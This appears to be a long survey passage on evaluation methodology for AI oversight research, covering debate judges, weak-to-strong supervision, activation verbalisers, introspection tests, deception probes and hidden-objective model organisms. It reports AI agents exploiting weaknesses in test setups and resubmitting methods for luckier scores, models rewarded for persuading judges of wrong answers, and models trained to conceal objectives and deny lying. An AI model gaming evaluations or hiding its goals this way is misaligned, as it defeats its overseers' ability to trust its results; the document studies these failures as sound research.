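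The table compares how many problems each model could solve alone with the gain from adding a critic. The gain is relative to a judge who hears only the proposer defend its solution.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
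| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained clear. The second pair had a wider gap in problem-solving ability than the first, yet its judge gained nothing, so a large gap was not enough for debate to help. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Elasky and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

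The result suggests another baseline, the critic's own score, which a judge would get by simply repeating the critic's verdict. An improvement over the unaided judge therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge weighed the critic's argument. The researchers read transcripts to investigate this, and report that the successful judges tended to check the critic's claims while the others tended to summarise them. They also found that a single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

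### Judges who already know the answer

A task can be hard for one kind of judge and easy for another. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They recruited 507 people for several experiments, choosing them so that about half began with the wrong general belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, people picked a statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

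The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change, while accuracy among people who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below chance, so readers who forgot their first answer and tossed a coin would have risen to about 50%, which would account for more than half of the 16-point gain. With roughly 100 people in each experiment, the margin of error is about ten points, so the final 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss.

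The language model judges had the opposite problem. When they were not instructed to hold a particular belief, the larger models already chose the true statement about 85% to 93% of the time before the debate. After it, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash started at 92.9%, so it could have gained only about seven points.

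Carro and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the use of weaker AI judges. The larger models' results may partly reflect a task that was too easy. But the small model Gemma 3 4B had room to improve, and the debates lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%, so an easy task doesn't explain its result.

### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong supervision is another way to study the same problem. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The hope is that the strong model will work out what the teacher meant and surpass it, as a capable AI system might do with imperfect human supervision. Researchers score the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

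PGR = (strong model trained by the method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, a strong model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the same model trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A method that only matches the teacher's accuracy scores 0, and one that matches training on correct labels scores 1.

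PGR is the adjusted score with the weak teacher in place of the best trivial heuristic, so a method can have a high PGR even when a trivial heuristic does better. If a simple rule that ignores the teacher is right 76% of the time in the example, that rule has a PGR of 0.8. The method would then have an adjusted score of (75 − 76)/(80 − 76), or −25%, despite its PGR of 0.75.

Debate researchers use the same formula with an unaided judge as the baseline. Khan and colleagues report a PGR of about 60% for debate with language model judges. With human judges, who scored 60% unaided and 88% with debate, the PGR depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. If people who read the text would score 89%, debate recovered (88 − 60)/(89 − 60), or 97% of the gap. But the study used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so the true ceiling may be near 100%, which would lower the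 PGR to 70%.

How much a method helps also depends on the score without it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge that supplied the rewards. In the debate version, the model also learned to write critiques that would persuade the judge a solution was wrong. The model's best score was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between training without debate and training on the correct answers, or 45% of the gap.

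That comparison is demanding because its starting point is a model already trained with the judge. The judge itself could solve 66.7% of the problems. Measured from that score, ordinary training would recover 56% of the gap and debate 75%. PGRs from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same kind of starting point.

The effect of critiques later in training matters more than the two-point gain. Without critiques, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers and its accuracy fell, whereas with them its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. But this worked only with a limit on critique length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length.

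### Nine agents and a prepared testbed

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, an Anthropic study published in April 2026, put PGR under much heavier optimization pressure. The researchers asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to invent better training methods. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Each agent could write code, run experiments, share findings with the others and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

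Each of the three tasks has a test on similar data and an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source or of a different difficulty.

| Task for the strong model | Training and similar test data | Out-of-distribution test data |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two chat replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Decide whether a mathematics answer is right | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
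| Decide whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The researchers designed these tasks to resist shortcuts. They checked that a model could not solve them by recalling its training data alone. On the programming task, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model would not learn to reject every solution to a hard problem. They also collected programs from a variety of language models so that one model's style would not reveal which programs were correct.

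Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. They did best when each was given a different, deliberately vague research direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

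The comparison with people is not quite even, because the researchers tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test data into tuning data, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated.

A high PGR can also include gains that have little to do with the teacher. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 versions of the strong model and combined their predictions. Doing this would probably also have helped a model trained on correct labels. Unless the ceiling model was combined from several versions in the same way, part of the 0.93 comes from combining models.

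### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution tests

On mathematics, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right, because solvers who get a problem right all reach the same answer, while their mistakes tend to differ. Choosing the answer by vote is a sensible way to solve mathematics problems, but here it made the teacher unnecessary, so a high score doesn't show that a weak model can supervise a strong one. Voting would also fail wherever most solvers make the same mistake.

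On code, the agents worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which of these groups contained more correct programs. The programs came from many models to prevent reliance on one model's style, but the models differed in quality. Balancing the labels within each level of difficulty didn't remove this clue, because the labels were still unbalanced within each group.

The agents also raised their scores by exploiting other weaknesses in the test setup. None of the researchers had predicted any of these tricks, and when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

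The researchers ran the main search on chat preferences because that task had resisted the shortcuts, and kept mathematics and code for checking whether methods carried over. Chat may have resisted them better because there is no obvious way to decide which of two replies is better by voting or calculation. It may still have other shortcuts, such as preferring longer replies.

Out-of-distribution tests, the usual safeguard against shortcuts, did not expose the shortcuts in the mathematics and code tasks. Methods that relied on patterns in the data also scored well on the AIME problems and the harder programming problems, probably because the new tests changed the problems but not how the researchers had collected candidate solutions. The most frequent answer would then still tend to be right, and programs from a better model would still tend to be correct. New data can't expose a shortcut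 if they preserve the pattern it depends on, as new CoinRun levels would if they kept the coin at the end.

### Moving the methods to other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets. They tested two that the agents had developed on chat data, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code.

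These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the two methods on mathematics or code. They don't rule out shortcuts completely, because the programming data still contained differences between the models that wrote the programs. A strong model could learn to use those differences during training even if nobody designed the method to do so. Repeating the training with random labels in place of the teacher's would help show how much of each score came from the teacher.

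The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people found helpful. The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's preferences. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

This method was probably not the one that had reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report calls it one of the best and gives it a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The larger model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too crude. One unsuccessful attempt is therefore limited evidence that the agents' methods fail on larger models. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers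 Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents again competed to raise benchmark scores, but a separate evaluator kept the held-out data from them.

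## Tests of methods that read a model's internals

Anthropic's automated agents found ways to score highly on mathematics without relying on the weak teacher. Methods that read a model's internals can also pass their tests by a shortcut. Researchers build these methods to learn what a model knows or intends beyond what it writes, but anyone could work out the answers to many of the tests from the visible text.

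### Verbalisers without activations

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A verbaliser is a second language model that receives a target model's activations and answers questions about them in English. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts one token's activations into a model with no special training. LIT feeds the activations of every token in a layer to a model trained to answer questions about activations.

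The test came from earlier studies of verbalisers. For example, the target model read a text about the United States, and the verbaliser had to name the country's currency. Other questions asked for an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. The verbaliser was a copy of the target model, with extra training in LIT's case. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over six categories of question.

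| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the control on average, though LIT did better on some categories, such as athletes' sports on Llama (0.84 against 0.76). Patchscopes scored low even under lenient scoring. It inserts the activation at each layer of the verbaliser in turn, and the usual scoring accepts an item if any of the resulting answers contains the right word. With a single insertion, its accuracy on Llama ranged from 6% to 16%.

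This control has the same limit as a hypothesis-only baseline. LIT had no access to the text, so it must have used some information from the activations. That information may be the target model's knowledge that the currency is the dollar, or just the words "United States", from which the verbaliser could supply the dollar itself.

To test whether the text alone was enough to answer the questions, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. This method averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, so the activations contain enough of the text to explain LIT's score. The researchers say that this method always scores higher when the verbalisers also read only one layer, but in their figures LIT still scores higher on both questions about athletes. With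 only one token's activation, the reconstructions were poorer and the best average was about 0.31, below Patchscopes' 0.38.

### When the two models know different facts

A better test needs facts that the target model was trained on and the verbaliser wasn't. Li and colleagues wrote biographies and interviews of invented people and trained the target model on them. Each person had a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. In one version, these attributes fitted the associations of the person's name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they invented the attributes too.

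When the attributes fitted the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only control. When the attributes were shuffled, LIT's score fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so the verbaliser was probably guessing from the names. With invented attributes, both methods scored zero on every question, although a separate check showed that the target model had learned the facts.

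The zeros are hard to interpret on their own, because a model may have learned a fact without representing it in a readable form every time a person's name appears in its input. In a larger version with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations was right only about 25% of the time.

Two further experiments are more revealing. Li and colleagues taught the verbaliser the invented facts as well, and then tried it on a target model that had never learned them. These are averages over the six attributes:

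| Which models had learned the invented facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target and verbaliser | 24% | 35% |
| Verbaliser only | 27% | 37% |

The verbaliser did no worse when the target model contained no information about these people. Some of its right answers may have been picked by chance from the ten options, especially for Patchscopes, which had many attempts. Either way, the scores are not evidence of what information the target model contained. All these experiments used question answering and models with about 8 billion parameters, so results may differ for larger verbalisers.

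### Newer verbalisers and the transcript

A natural language autoencoder is a newer kind of verbaliser made of two models. One writes an English explanation of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the explanations help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. A language model judge received one true account and eight edited copies, each with one or two false claims.

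The judge might recognize the false accounts from the edits alone, so Denamganaï also ran it with an explanation from a different conversation. The judge's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one. Its gain is the adjusted score, with the mismatched explanation as the heuristic and a perfect ranking as the ceiling. For example, a judge that scores 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.56 with the wrong one has a gain of 12.5%.

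Judges who read the explanations gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92% to 100% for judges who read the conversation itself. The explanations helped identify which conversation an account came from, so they conveyed the general subject but not reliable details. Another recent verbaliser, an Activation Oracle, gave a gain of 19%. That may understate its ability, because Denamganaï prompted it only with "Describe this text." and used a layer it had not been trained on.

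Questions that can be answered from the transcript can reveal a bad verbaliser, but they can't show that a good one adds any information. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked by rerunning the model without the hint. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint. Judges could infer little from the explanations about the hint's effect once Denamganaï had chosen test items on which knowing the correct answers gave no advantage.

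### Asking a model about its own state

Some researchers skip the verbaliser and ask the model itself. In a 2025 study, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and had it predict the group of a new sentence. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that the model could monitor its internal states.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compared the model with a small classifier given only the input embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each token before any processing. With the same number of examples, the classifier did at least as well as the model. The model could therefore have predicted the groups from the meaning or wording of the sentences.

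In another experiment, Singh and colleagues derived the groups from randomly shuffled labels, which removed most of the groups' connection with meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the larger group. This is weaker evidence, since a model might be able to report meaningful features of its state but not arbitrary ones.

The same problem affected a study in which models predicted whether they would trust their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55% on the two versions of the task for Llama 3 70B. The model scored 46% and 54%, and chance was about 33%.

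Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey used a test that a model could not pass by reading its input alone. Lindsey added the representation of a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes did, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection in this condition as well. They also failed to tell the two interventions apart when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer. Their reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Lindsey's model, which is not available outside Anthropic.

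In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with their benchmark, Introspect-Bench. Models had to predict, without writing out any reasoning, a particular word of their own reply or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. They also had to identify which of five versions of a question had produced a given reply, and guess a secret word from clues they had written themselves. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (*p* = 0.021).

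The two papers disagree partly because of their baselines. Naphade and colleagues compared each model with other language models, which had no special information about how that model behaves. Singh and colleagues used a classifier trained on examples of the answers it had to predict. A similar classifier, trained on a few hundred of a model's past choices, would be a harder baseline for models to beat on Introspect-Bench. The clue-guessing task also left little room for improvement, as nearly every model scored above 90%.

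Naphade and colleagues count any accurate calculation of the model's own behaviour as introspection, while Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own internal states. A model asked which option it would choose may simply choose one, and its answer could be more accurate than another model's prediction because no other model has exactly the same preferences. In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, so it wasn't just repeating those answers. But asking for a prediction may have made it consider the dilemma more carefully, an explanation Naphade and colleagues suggest for a different model.

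### What deception detectors respond to

The usual tool for detecting deception from activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish honest from deceptive examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train one. Researchers instruct a model to pretend to be honest or deceptive, then feed it the same factual statement in both cases, cut off before the end. The probe learns to identify which instruction the model received.

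Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the result is equally consistent with probes that detect a style of instruction, since the instruction defines the training labels.

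Probes performed unevenly on realistic lies. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe trained with the standard instructions scored 0.374. The best alternative instructions raised this to 0.697, but the researchers picked them by their score on the same test, which inflates the result just as reporting the best of several random guessers would.

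Probes also raise false alarms on honest text that resembles deception. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published probes on honest material such as sarcasm, translations and speech in character, and both often flagged it as deceptive.

Detectors that read only text can have similar problems. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and could also tell apart two models that were both honest.

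Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a benchmark that includes several kinds of lie to test whether detectors that work on one kind also work on others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained probes on separate data and tested them on four Liars' Bench subsets. For comparison, they also trained a probe on half of each subset and tested it on the other half. The table gives AUROC for Mistral Small 3.1.

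| What the model lies about | Probe trained on separate data | Probe trained on the same subset |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, such as being an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about hazardous science | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to carry out a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Every lie in the bottom row is a denial of knowledge, so a probe trained on that subset could score well by recognising denials. The last column therefore doesn't establish that the activations contain a clear sign of lying that better training could find. A probe with no useful signal would score about 0.5, so the one that scored 0.13 in the bottom row must have been tracking some feature that was more common in the honest answers.

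### Detectors and readers of the transcript

A language model that reads the transcript is a natural baseline for a lie detector. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and trained models to answer whether they had lied. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it included, but on new kinds AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above that of the same models with a suitable prompt and no training. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, which are another kind, but detectors trained on other lies almost never caught feigned inability.

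Larger models that only read the transcript often did better, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99. Part of the test may be too easy, because in some settings the prompt openly told the model to lie. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review them with full information.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to build test cases with more reliable labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Each model mentioned its secret in its written reasoning but denied it in its answer. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

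| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |
| New probe | Activations after the question "Did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Earlier probe | Activations during the answer | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to unrelated questions | 0.50 |

When the researchers prompted the original models to lie instead, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning scored 0.81 to 0.85. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's lead on trained lies is partly an artefact, because they selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. In their summary of *Did you lie?*, they add that the earlier probe and the unrelated questions also failed when a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide the user's gender, so only the new probe failed specifically because of training.

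Low scores are just as hard to interpret when nobody knows whether a model is lying. A model trained to deny something may believe its denial, or may produce it automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of test models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Google DeepMind's *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector* argues more generally that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

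### The same denial from two models

One way to check that a lie detector isn't relying on wording is to test it on a statement that is a lie from one model and honest from another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both denied having a goal that only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told the lies from the honest denials. A probe that read activations across many layers and tokens distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

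The researchers designed the training data to block simple shortcuts. In many examples, they took a conversation containing an honest or a deceptive answer and added the question "Did you answer accurately?" with the reply "Yes" or "No". All four combinations appeared, so neither the first answer nor the reply was enough on its own to tell whether the reply was a lie. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for conversation length and number of messages.

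This is much stronger evidence than a high score on one set of lies, and it came from the same kind of trained models on which Cooney and colleagues' probes had done poorly. But the model that lied had also been trained intensively on the goal, so its activations may have differed because the subject was familiar instead of because it was lying. Testing a third model that had learned just as much about the goal but didn't have it would separate these two explanations.

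### Traces of narrow training

Training a model on a narrow subject can leave traces in its activations that are present even when it processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had trained to have a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

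The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the differences between their activations on the first five tokens. Patchscopes turned these averages into words, of which 20% to 80% were relevant to the hidden subject, depending on the type of model. Adding the averages to a model's activations while it wrote also made it produce text like its training data. For example, the cat-loving model wrote "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

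To measure how useful this was, Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 investigate each model and describe what it had been trained for. GPT-5 identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models when it had the activation results and five test prompts, and for 82% when it had the activation results and no prompts. An investigator without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

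The method therefore passed the kind of control that the verbalisers had failed. But the test models may be unusually easy to read. Their training documents all shared a subject, so a model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time, whatever the text. When the researchers removed this constant component, predictions got worse on the training documents in all three models they tested, and better on ordinary web text in two of them. Broad training for chat left little or no trace, so a hidden flaw that arose during such training might be much harder to find.

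Minder and colleagues tried several ways to weaken the traces. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents made them much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, no investigator could reliably name even the general subject. But the models also absorbed the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. Using fewer training documents had the same two effects. Suppressing selected concepts during training helped little. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the unusual trait that the training is meant to produce.

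### A hidden objective that questioning did not reveal

Another way to make a test harder is to train the model to conceal its objective. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting them, for instance by recommending films or writing numbers with needless decimal places. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

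They then measured how well simple methods could uncover the objective. Before the last stage of training, an automated interrogator often got the model to confess. Afterwards, the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the objective. This was partly by design, since the model had trained against the same interrogator. But two methods that had not been part of the training also failed. One asked the model to write the user's next message, and the other had it complete a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. In the original model, these had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively.

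Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into many separate features. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a flaw, whether it was recommending films or adding decimal places. The same feature responded to the documents about reward models.

This result does not yet show that reading internals succeeded where reading text failed. The researchers knew the objective when they searched the features, and the feature they found also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the objective.

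The text baselines were also narrow, because they counted only statements about reward models. The model's odd habits still showed in its replies. For example, it wrote in one that July has "31.0 days". An investigator who read many ordinary replies might have noticed the pattern even if the model never disclosed it.

Confessions are an unreliable measure with Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues found that the ordinary model falsely said it had hidden goals, had been trained to conceal them or gamed evaluations on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions.

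## Criteria for choosing a task

Before running their main experiment, researchers could have found most of the failures described so far by scoring a one-line rule, hiding part of the input, or repeating the training with a useless signal. The table lists eight criteria for a task, based on these failures.

| Criterion | How to check it | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The claim exists in writing before training starts | Name the intended objective and a result that would count against it | Researchers can read almost any result as a success |
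| The best simple rule leaves room above it | Score several rules and compare the headroom with the sampling error | A high score is little evidence of learning |
| Part of the input is not enough | Train or prompt a model with the rest hidden | The wording may give away the answers |
| The simple rule and the objective disagree on some items | Build matched pairs or move the shortcut | No score on this test can tell the two apart |
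| A random training signal does not raise the score | Repeat the training with random rewards or labels | The model may have had the ability already |
| Judges reject the simple rule's output | Mix it, unlabelled, with the model's output | Training will teach whatever rule the judges follow |
| The model can do the task but does not do it yet | Measure the starting score and test the necessary skill separately | A low final score may only mean inability, and a high one may be nothing new |
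| Success carries over to a different dataset | Test on data that other people collected in another way | The model may have learned one dataset's quirks |

### The claim and the simple rules

The first step in choosing a task is to state the claim the experiment is meant to test, because that claim determines which heuristics count as trivial. For example, copying three sentences from an article may produce a summary that satisfies a publisher, but it doesn't show that a model understands the article.

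Writing the claim down early also makes it harder to fit the claim to the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, teams of AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, out of models. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and the system then locked the text. A human team can do much the same with a dated document.

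The search for simple rules should cover constant answers, answer length, position and keywords, as well as copying if the output is text. It should also use the metric that the researchers plan to report. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a problem of this kind in R-Judge, where a model reads records of an agent's actions and says whether they were unsafe. The benchmark's main metric is F1 for the "unsafe" label. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" has a precision of *π* and a recall of 1, so

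F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

When 52.7% of the records are unsafe, labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Labeling every record unsafe gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Headroom also has to be larger than the sampling error. The standard error of a percentage score is at most 10 points with 25 items and 3.5 points with 200. The August 2026 study accepted benchmarks with as few as 25 independently scorable items, though the average was about 200. A 25-item benchmark could detect only very large gains.

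Choosing the best of many attempts makes noise a bigger problem. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that this inflates the top score. The agents also tried to exploit the noise. Of 39 methods that the researchers confirmed as cheating, 26 were unchanged resubmissions made in the hope of a luckier score.

A task with enough headroom can lose it as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. On 29 of them, the leading models' scores were so close together that small differences were hard to interpret. This was true of 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so choosing a recent benchmark helps only a little.

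### Pairs, control runs and judges

A high partial-input score is a reason to investigate a task, but not always to reject it. Models trained on full sentence pairs often used the premise even when the hypothesis alone revealed the answer. Items for which the simple rule and the objective lead to different answers, such as matched pairs, are more important.

Pairs can also block a shortcut during training. One agent in the August 2026 study was training a small model not to repeat falsehoods under pressure. Training only on texts with a false statement could have taught the model to contradict whatever it read, so the agent made two versions of each text that differed only in whether one statement was true. It trained the model to continue the true version and correct the false one. Of the methods tried against deception, this one worked best. It closed 82% of the gap between the untrained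 model's score and a perfect score on the tests that the agents were optimising.

The control run with random rewards or labels checks whether a model learned something from its supervision. Random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the gain that correct rewards did. Researchers who test a model without training it don't need this control.

If people supply the training signal, they should see the simple rule's output before training starts. OpenAI changed both its dataset and its labellers after the first labellers preferred copied sentences. Labellers may be right to prefer a copy, for example when it is accurate and the paraphrase isn't, and the researchers then need a different task. If the labellers are wrong, the researchers need better labellers or clearer instructions. Researchers can usually tell which is the case by judging the same examples themselves and comparing the choices.

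### Two published sets of rules

The August 2026 study required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark for a given kind of misbehaviour. A score below 0.9 left room for improvement, while a score near zero might have meant that the model lacked the ability. The researchers also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check that the labels were right and that bad responses showed the misbehaviour rather than confusion about the task.

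The lower limit would exclude some good tasks. Llama 3.1 8B started below 1% on the logic puzzles where only correct rewards helped it, so the 0.05 minimum would have ruled them out. A separate test of the necessary skill is a better guide than the starting score alone. The upper limit doesn't exclude tasks that simple rules can solve. A benchmark would pass even if the model started at 0.6 and a keyword rule scored 0.95.

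Reading 25 examples takes little time and catches obvious errors, but a flaw that affects one example in 20 has a 28% chance of not appearing among them. Reading also can't reveal most annotation artifacts, which show up only across many examples.

The study's check for side effects was also fairly weak. The researchers rejected methods that clearly lowered a model's scores in college-level knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But the check would miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions dropped in all ten of the main runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but drops in all ten runs would be very unlikely if training had no effect.

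Zhu and colleagues' checklist for people who build tests of agents covers the grader and the published results in more detail. They recommend writing a program that solves every task, to prove the tasks are possible, and examining surprising results in trial runs. For instance, an agent that passes only the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

They applied this advice to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In trial runs, agents consistently succeeded at making a web application contact a forbidden server. But the agents could contact the server themselves, and blocking this lowered their success rates by 10%. Someone who reviewed only failed runs would have missed the problem.

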